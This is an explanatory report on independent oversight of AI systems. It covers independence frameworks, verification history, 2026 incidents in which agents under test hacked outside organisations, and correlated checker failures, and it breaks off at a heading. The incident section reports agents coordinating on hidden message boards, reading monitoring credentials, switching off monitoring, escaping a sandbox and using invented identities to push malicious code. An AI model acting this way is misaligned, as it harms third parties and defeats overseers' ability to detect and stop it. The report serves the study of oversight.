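# Independent oversight of AI systems: whether watchers can sit outside the system they monitor

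## What it means for a watcher to be independent

Independent oversight of artificial intelligence means having people, organisations or programs that do not depend on an AI system look for its errors. The practice is older than AI. Companies have long had outside accountants check their books, and NASA has a separate team examine the software of its most important missions. Here, a *watcher* is anyone or anything tasked with noticing an AI system's errors, such as a reviewer, a monitoring program, an auditor or an accident investigator.

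A company might let an AI agent approve its suppliers' invoices. (An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts through other software without a person approving each step.) The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and approves it if all three match. A second program checks the agent's decisions overnight and writes a report, which an accounts employee reads in the morning. Is the second program outside the system it monitors, and is the employee?

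### Where the system ends

Whether a watcher is outside the system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the language model, the checking program and the employee are both outside it, provided the program does not run on the same model. If the system also includes the software around the model (the connectors that fetch the invoices, the safeguards, the logs), the checking program is inside, because it gets its invoices through the same connectors and its list of decisions from the same logs. The employee is still outside. If the system is the whole company, the employee is inside too, perhaps working for the manager who bought the agent. A supplier who complains about a missing payment would be outside, and so would a tax inspector.

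*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) illustrates the same puzzle with a factory line that ends in a human quality inspector. A manager can describe the line as an automated process overseen by a person, or as one system that includes the person. The factory is the same either way, but the description can change what is judged to have failed when a faulty product reaches a customer. Under the first description, the machinery failed and the inspector missed it, while under the second, the whole system failed, including the inspector. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, but point out that it can affect how people run the line.

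So a claim that a watcher is independent means little until someone states the system's boundary. Below, *the system* has the widest boundary and includes the AI model, its tools, safeguards, logs and operators, and the organisation that runs it.

### Four kinds of independence

Professional codes for auditors mostly treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that this is too crude for AI agents. They instead grade an audit on three scales: independence of control (who controls the auditor), of components (which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system), and of evidence (who could have tampered with it). This report adds independence of judgement for human reviewers, whose own ability to detect problems Ghanem and Al-Bander leave out of their model.

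A watcher has independence of control when those responsible for the system do not appoint, pay, instruct or dismiss it. Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to the invoice company and pays the bill. The auditor then runs the invoices through the same AI model that the agent uses, accepts the agent's own monthly summary as the record, and begins from the agent's list of approvals. This auditor has independence of control and nothing else. Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss almost the same case and give it a grade of zero, "however impressive its mandate". (Most outside audits of algorithms do not get even that far, since the audited company pays for them.)

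Independence of components means that the watcher shares no model, training data, software or data feed with the system, so that the two do not fail for the same reason. A clerk who matches paper invoices to paper orders by hand has this independence. The clerk may still lack other kinds of independence if the team that runs the agent employs the clerk, chooses which papers to hand over, and attaches the agent's verdict to them. Mistakes can also coincide without shared components, because a person and a program can both get the same difficult invoice wrong.

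A watcher has independence of judgement if it forms a view before seeing the system's answer, or without ever seeing it. A member of the agent's own operating team has this independence if they mark each invoice "pay" or "query" before opening the agent's decision, even though they still work for the operators, read invoice details that the agent's software extracted, and rely on files that colleagues could edit. This kind of independence is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency of people to accept an automated answer even when other evidence contradicts it. *Beyond Automation* (2026), an article on doctors who work with AI, describes how the bias can reduce an independent evaluator to a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output.

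Finally, a watcher has independence of evidence when neither the system nor its operator could have altered or selected the watcher's records unnoticed. A second copy of the invoice agent could have this kind of independence and no other. The operators would run it, and it would use the same model and start from the first copy's decisions. But it would work from a complete log of digitally signed entries, and an outside party would hold a fingerprint of the log, which would make a later change to any entry detectable.

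The three scales of Ghanem and Al-Bander run from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Components in common | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but common tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs under the provider's control |
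| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a common cloud | Signed records and an outside witness to the log |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component in common, a separate data path, and rule-based checks that the auditor can rerun alone | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

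An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, on the grounds that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one of the three. An audit cannot score above 1 on components if either side keeps its model and tools secret, because unknown components are not counted as independent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander try the scheme on an invoice-matching agent much like the one above. In the weakest arrangement, the agent reports on itself, and the audit scores zero throughout. In the next, the company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to read the provider's logs. The overall grade stays at zero because a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fooled the first agent would tend to fool the second as well, and an operator could rewrite the log without leaving a trace. In the strongest arrangement, an outside firm repeats the matching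 with another vendor's model and a fixed set of rules, on tamper-evident records. The rules catch a duplicate invoice and the records expose the rewritten log, but the hidden instruction might still fool the new model. The grade is 2 because the company still pays the firm.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model such comparisons numerically. In their model, an outside firm that uses the company's own model family and has tamper-evident records finds and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. An in-house team with a different model and well-protected records reaches 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about its tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them (they assume, for example, that an internal team passes on 60% of what it catches), so the figures don't show how often real audits succeed. They do illustrate that an external watcher is not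 necessarily independent.

None of the grades measures how much the records cover. A company that sells verification services applied the scheme to its own register of 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because its instrument might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases the reading stopped at exactly the instrument's size limit. Such a record can be genuine, signed and witnessed, but still be evidence only about the beginning of a document. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

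### Where the principle comes from

Much of this vocabulary comes from spacecraft and weapons programmes. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides the independence of a software-checking team into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. Managerial independence means they belong to a different organisation and decide what to test, how and when. Financial independence means the developers do not control their budget. IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, defined the same three parts in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, its standard for software verification and validation. The current edition dates from August 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

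In practice, a watcher can be independent in one respect but not another. The Council described a safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme. But some of its money for checking Shuttle software came from that programme.

NASA set up a permanent verification programme in 1993, after recommendations from the Council and from the commission on the Challenger accident. *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, now requires independent verification for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion, among others. It also rules out any "actual or perceived" conflict of interest between developer and checker.

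Independence of control, as used here, combines managerial and financial independence. Technical independence covers both components and judgement. The older scheme has no separate category for independence of evidence. The closest it comes is IEEE's advice that checkers who use off-the-shelf tools should verify the data they feed into them. This gap matters more with an AI agent, because the agent and its provider often produce the logs that an auditor reads.

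In *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*, Shneiderman (2016) applied the principle to algorithms in general, citing a recent driverless-car crash as a warning. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* describes the body he wanted, a National Algorithm Safety Board that would review how such programs work, investigate their failures and inform the public. Shneiderman's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017) lists three kinds of oversight: planning oversight before an algorithm is used, continuous monitoring during use, and retrospective analysis after something goes wrong. His example of monitoring is the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, and his model for retrospective analysis is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. *Independent Oversight*, from the AI practices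 catalogue of CSIRO, Australia's research agency, lists much the same three activities but extends the last to near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not.

### What separation buys and what it costs

One argument for independence is that checkers inside a development company feel the pressure of deadlines and colleagues, and a developer who controls their budget can spend it on something else. According to the National Research Council, the US Air Force also believed that the mere presence of a capable outside team made developers more careful.

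Independence can also mean not sharing the builders' assumptions. People tend to test a system with the same ideas they used to build it, and IEEE values a "fresh viewpoint" for catching subtle errors that those too close to the work overlook. NASA reports that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in Shuttle and Space Station systems well into their operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. These accounts are useful but limited, because NASA and the Air Force were describing their own programmes and neither account compares the results with what an equally well-funded internal team would have found.

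An outsider's report that finds no problems may also persuade people who would dismiss the same report from the developer. This is presumably why NASA worries about conflicts of interest that are only perceived.

Distance from the system also has disadvantages. The Air Force told the Council that the further a checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. Insiders also know the system, and Manheim and Homewood treat that knowledge as a condition of oversight, since a reviewer must be able to recognise a failure to detect it. A further review may catch a reviewer's slip, but more reviewing will not help if no reviewer understands the system well enough to see a certain kind of failure. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, divides the problems of human oversight into lack of competence and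 wrong incentives. Independence can at best fix the incentives. CSIRO adds that qualified people for independent boards are hard to find.

IEEE's standard includes forms of independence between full separation and none. In its classical form, the checkers are separate from the developers in technical work, management and money, though the two groups still work closely together. In the integrated form, the checkers sit beside the developers and review unfinished work, but another organisation manages and pays them. This makes their reviews faster but their view of the work less fresh, and they remain free to object. An embedded assessor at an AI company, who works inside the developer but belongs to an outside organisation, is closest to this integrated form. IEEE uses "embedded" differently, for checkers who are the developer's own staff and have very little independence of any kind.

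### Noticing, reporting, investigating and stopping

Suppose the employee in the accounts department sees that the agent has approved the same invoice twice, the second time with a different bank account. Noticing the error doesn't ensure that anyone else learns of it, so Ghanem and Al-Bander use one probability that an auditor catches a fault and another that the auditor reports it. IEEE makes reporting part of managerial independence by requiring that checkers be able to send their findings to the programme's managers without first asking the developers for approval.

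Investigating means finding out why the agent approved the invoice twice and whether it has done so before. That takes records, time and people who will answer questions, and the employee may have none of these. An outside body may need legal power to get them. Shneiderman's slides list subpoena power, the power to enforce recommendations and the degree of independence as separate items, so a board could be wholly independent and still be unable to make a company open its files or change anything.

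The power to stop the system is a separate matter. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override its output or interrupt it where appropriate, though the EU has deferred the duties for such systems to December 2027 at the earliest. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says these people need both the authority and the technical means to deactivate the system. Manheim and Homewood draw roughly the same line between oversight, which detects and remedies failures or sets rules from above, and control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures. In their terms, oversight can prevent a failure only through some form of control.

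When an employee oversees an AI agent that makes a company's payments, the timing of the check determines whether the employee is inside the payment process or outside it. If every payment needs the employee's signature, the employee can stop a bad one but is also part of the process, so a wrong payment is partly the employee's own error. If the agent pays within seconds and a checking program runs at night, the employee who reads the program's report has no part in the decision but learns of it only after the money has gone.

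## Who noticed first in recent AI incidents

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that agents they were testing or training had broken into the computers of unrelated organisations. In some cases the companies did not find out for months. These incidents offer some evidence on whether insiders or outsiders notice an AI system's errors first, although the best-known one suggests a simpler answer than the others do.

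### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's own monitoring detected them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security data to separate real warnings from daily noise, and several warnings taken together revealed the intrusion. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", so the company detected the attack at most five days after it began.

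Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but it didn't know whose. To find out what the agent had done, its staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Although Hugging Face was outside the attacking system, it depended for a while on AI companies whose tools it did not control.

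The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own security alert came on 19 July, it discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it publicly admitted the link on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a conference talk by OpenAI to reconstruct how the company made the link. OpenAI's investigators found that their agents had some Hugging Face logins and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, evidently without suspecting its own agents.

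On this account, the victim noticed first, and the developer took about another week to recognise its own part. But OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board where agents meant to work separately left each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

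A week later, the service that held the message board failed because the agents' activity overloaded it. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, removed the exposed logins, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. The people running the response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

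OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour that led to the attack about six weeks before it happened, and Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. Hugging Face could not have seen the signs in May and June. Different people at OpenAI saw different signs, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put them together. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

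One likely reason for the difference is that the activity was easier to recognize as a problem at Hugging Face, where any outsider controlling the servers is an emergency. During a hacking test, an agent's odd behavior may just look like part of the test. The staff on call in June would have had to decide that the agent's attacks were not the kind the test was meant to produce.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The monitoring it did have was within the agents' reach. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including login details for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face's monitoring was on its own side of the attack and did not rely on anything the agents had already compromised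 at OpenAI.

### Breaches that the victims missed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records for similar incidents, and it found three. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a start-up that runs such tests for AI developers, supplied the practice networks. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they attacked three real organisations.

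Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without noticing it.

The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so if Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might still not know. Here the insiders noticed first because only they had the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each model did.

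Still, Anthropic needed more than the records to notice the incidents. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. An employee who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look through all of them and something specific to look for, a model that had reached the internet from a sealed environment.

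The transcripts also contained fairly explicit warnings. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and in all four runs that affected one of the organisations, this reasoning included the conclusion that the target was real, but the model carried on. In a different incident, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped its attack. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular read the reasoning at the time in either case. Anthropic now says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped find the problem sooner.

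An outside service caught part of one incident. A Claude model had published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after roughly an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The checks used no information about Anthropic or its test, but PyPI's team did not know where the package had come from until Anthropic told them.

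A similar but smaller incident happened in Philadelphia on 18 July, when another Claude model filled in a form on a police website and claimed to have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. The spam filter prevented the harm, but such a filter does not alert an AI company that its model is sending false tips.

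Other developers then learned of the fault in Irregular's tests. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during its exercises and that one had broken into a real website. OpenAI disclosed this in a second statement on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta announced a similar breach on 5 August, and an Irregular spokesperson traced it to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. It is unclear whether Irregular would have found the OpenAI case without Anthropic's call, but the order of events suggests that the call helped.

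### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. On 25 July it began a set of hacking exercises with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave them internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* records that its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. AISI stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. It told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, and the public learned of it the next day.

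Agents took 19 forbidden actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to try to persuade a human reviewer to accept the code. The reviewer recognised the code as harmful and rejected it.

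It is unclear from the published dates whether this reviewer or AISI's security team first noticed that something was wrong. The security team saw an unusual amount of data leaving the building's systems, so they knew that something was happening but not what. The reviewer saw a bad piece of code and had no reason to think that a government laboratory's test was behind it. Although the agent could invent people to vouch for the code, the reviewer could still judge it by reading it.

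AISI is harder to classify. It is outside OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was operating the models that week. If the system includes whoever runs the AI, AISI's security team was inside it, much like OpenAI's team on 19 July. AISI responded faster. The alert came three days after the tests began, and AISI stopped them at once, whereas OpenAI's agents had been active on its network for weeks. But AISI's situation was easier, since it ran far fewer agents for a much shorter time.

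### Cases without a clear first observer

After an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a security test in May, which Irregular had also run. The inquiry explains how the public learned of the breaches, but not when Google learned of them or whether any of the three companies noticed.

Much the same is true of a breach in Australia on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics, such as totals for health spending and drug subsidies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it 98 days later, on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government said that nobody's personal information had been accessed. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to come forward, and OpenAI has since apologised for both the access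 and the "delayed notification", according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI knew before the government did, but it doesn't show how OpenAI found out or how long it waited.

Some incidents were reported by people who were neither the developer nor the victim. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The government said it had no sign that its systems had been compromised. Transluce thought the activity resembled what it had seen from OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute it to them. An outside researcher can compare traces across many websites, which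 one website's owner usually cannot do, but may be unable to confirm whose agents were responsible without the developer's logs.

The clearest case of a company noticing an incident itself came on 20 September, when OpenAI's most advanced model escaped the closed environment it was supposed to work in. *What Also Happened*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that OpenAI announced the escape itself and paused the model until it could fix the problem. Thezvi harshly criticises OpenAI's earlier conduct and how deeply it buried this announcement, but credits the company with responding much faster than before. By then, OpenAI had spent two months looking for exactly this kind of behaviour.

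| Incident (2026) | First known notice | Signal | Time from event to notice | Developer learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs from late May | Automated security monitoring | At most five days | 20 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
| Claude models in three organisations, from April | Anthropic; PyPI had removed one package without knowing its source | Search of stored transcripts | Up to about three months | 23–24 July | 30 July |
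| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Irregular, as far as is known | Unknown | Unknown | 29 July | 4 August |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | AISI or the software reviewer; order unknown | Unusual data transfers; harmful code | Up to three days for AISI | OpenAI: 3 August; Anthropic: unknown | 4 August |
| Gemini in three companies, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September |
| Australian Medicare statistics, 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 24 September |
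| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, as far as is known | Unknown | Up to four months | Developer not confirmed | 28 September |
| OpenAI's most advanced model, 20 September | OpenAI, as far as is known | Unknown | At most ten days | By late September | Late September |

The table suggests that outsiders and insiders played different roles in detection, but it does not support a general rule that outsiders notice first. Victims and other outsiders noticed effects (an intruder, a harmful package, a bad piece of code) but could rarely tell where these came from. Developers and testers had the records that would explain the effects, but often did not look at them until someone outside gave them a reason.

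### Horizon, where the first to notice were not believed

When Hugging Face reported an attack by an AI agent, nobody accused the company of causing the damage, but the people who first noticed errors in the British Post Office's Horizon system were blamed for the problems themselves. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, supplied by Fujitsu and installed in Post Office branches from 1999. Subpostmasters ran most branches. They were self-employed, and their contracts made them answerable for money missing from their accounts.

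Soon after the installation, subpostmasters began to find shortfalls they could not explain. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, questioned his figures from 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Others phoned the helpline, and many remember hearing that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office demanded the missing money and took many subpostmasters to court. Over about 16 years, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

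The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Ten years later, in a case that Bates and more than 500 others had brought, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions.

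Horizon is a success for outside observers if the measure is who noticed first, because the subpostmasters were right from the beginning. They formed their own judgement by counting their cash, but they depended on others for evidence. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records, and the Post Office treated Horizon's totals as proof against subpostmasters who disputed them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had complete records of what happened on its own servers and could publish its findings without anyone's permission.

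Engineers inside Fujitsu also recorded and fixed bugs throughout these years. The public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in 2025 that a number of Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. Each subpostmaster saw only one set of false accounts and had little way to find other cases. The organisations that could have compared hundreds of complaints handled many of them as separate thefts.

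### What the public cases leave out

The AI incidents that reach the news will tend to overstate how often outsiders notice first. If a company catches an agent's error within a minute and nothing outside the company is affected, there is no victim to complain and usually no announcement. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim has its own security staff and often its own duty to inform customers.

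Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incidents occur in a year, and that outsiders notice 10 of them first and insiders notice the other 90. If nine incidents from each group become public, a reader of the news will count 18 and conclude that outsiders notice half of all incidents first, when they actually notice a tenth.

There are errors in the opposite direction too. If a victim never notices, like the two organisations that Anthropic reached, and the developer never searches its logs, nobody counts the incident. A victim may also notice and keep quiet. OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, but it has published only anonymised summaries, and by thezvi's account it leaves the decision to go public to the organisations affected. Some of those organisations may have detected the activity before OpenAI wrote to them.

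How a developer classifies incidents also affects what becomes public. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had used wikis as message boards. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI regarded the wiki use as another example of the misalignment it had already described in its research, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. It regarded the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and followed the usual process for breaches, which led to prompt disclosure. The company now admits that the distinction is getting harder to maintain and that the industry has no common standard for reporting misalignment.

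The known cases are also not independent. Anthropic searched its transcripts because of OpenAI's disclosure, which followed an investigation for which Hugging Face supplied the last piece of information. Irregular contacted OpenAI after hearing from Anthropic, and Meta's case involved the same fault. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, several of these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer. A tally of who noticed first would therefore include some incidents that came to light because of a single outside discovery, and would list some of those as noticed from inside.

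Finally, most of these incidents are break-ins or attempted break-ins, and most came out of tests that invited models to attack something. An intrusion can set off an alarm because it involves unauthorized access. An AI system that wrongly rejects a loan application or gives bad medical advice sets off no such alarm, and the person affected sees a single answer with no sign that it is wrong. The cases outsiders noticed in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about how well they would notice such mistakes.

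A complete list of incidents, with the first observer of each, would solve part of this problem, but the nearest thing so far is a count in a lawsuit. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging that the company misled the public about its products' safety and ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found on their own, NPR reports. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

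No court has yet ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" could cover anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that took over a server, so counts vary enormously with the definition. Thezvi cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

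OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company would continue to share information with the attorney general. California, however, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

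If the figure of 80 is roughly right, OpenAI knew of many more incidents than any outsider did, which would fit the expectation that insiders notice more than the news suggests. But the complaint also cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, so the company's count may also be too low. It is also impossible to tell from the total who noticed each case first, and OpenAI may have learned of some of the 80 from the organisations its agents had broken into.

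## Why separate checkers can make the same mistakes

Anthropic, Irregular and two of the victims could all have noticed the Claude break-ins described above, but none did at the time. Adding another watcher helps only if it catches something the existing ones miss. Two watchers can miss the same error because they share software, or because the error is hard for anyone to see.

### The chance that both miss an error

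Suppose two checkers review the decisions of an AI agent that approves invoices. Checker A misses a wrong approval with probability pA, and checker B with probability pB. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same wrong approval is pA × pB. If each misses 10% of wrong approvals, that chance is 1%.

If their misses are related, the true chance differs from pA × pB, and statisticians call the difference the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two checkers' misses, √(pA(1 − pA)) and √(pB(1 − pB)), gives the correlation, ρ (rho). Rearranging that definition gives the chance that both miss:

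P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

If the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0, knowing which errors one missed doesn't help predict which the other missed. If it is 1, both miss exactly the same errors, so the second checker adds nothing. The correlation is negative if each checker tends to catch what the other misses, and such a pair catches more errors than two equally accurate checkers whose misses are unrelated.

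A similar calculation shows how much a larger group is worth. Suppose n checkers each miss errors with probability p. If they are independent, the average of their results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so it becomes steadier as the group grows. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because checkers who err together do not cancel out each other's mistakes. The number of independent checkers that would give an equally steady average is therefore:

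effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten neighbours tells a pollster less than interviewing ten strangers. For checkers with a 10% miss rate, the two formulas give:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both checkers miss | Share of A's misses that B catches | Nine checkers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.44 | 4.9% | 51% | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1 |

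The middle row uses a correlation of 0.4375, which Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated from a panel of nine AI judges, described below. At that correlation, adding more checkers hardly helps, because the effective number of checkers never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers debated this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and a voting program accepts the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used a similar system that turned its signals red if the programs disagreed. These comparisons cannot reveal an error that both programs make.

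In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that the testing would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

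The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. At these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. Three or more programs failed in 704 of those cases, and eight failed together in two of them. One program from Virginia failed in 323 cases, and one from California failed in all of the same cases. If these two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

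Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Their programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these angles. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give wrong answers because of a computer's limited precision. This second fault made several programs fail together in only eight cases, so the same mistake does not always produce the same failures. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several mistakes that others made.

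Eckhardt and Lee had already offered a theory in 1985 of how this could happen without any contact between the programmers, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989. The theory starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one invoice error in five is hard, and that every checker misses half of the hard errors and none of the easy ones. Each checker then misses 10% of errors overall. Even if two checkers share no parts and never communicate, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, rather than the 1% given by multiplying their miss rates. The variation in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.44 between their misses.

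In this theory, two checkers built in the same way fail independently only if every error is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller also considered programs developed by different methods, each with its own hard inputs. If the errors that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than independent checkers would. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) formally modeled the correlated failures and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not do much to reduce them.

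The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It also counted programs as failing together whenever they failed on the same test case, even if their wrong outputs differed, so comparing the outputs would have exposed some of these failures. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the technique might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

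It may be impossible to prove that failures are independent in life-critical software, where independence matters most. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

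The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing several versions of the same program. Language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Whether it makes software more reliable depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

### Language models that err alike

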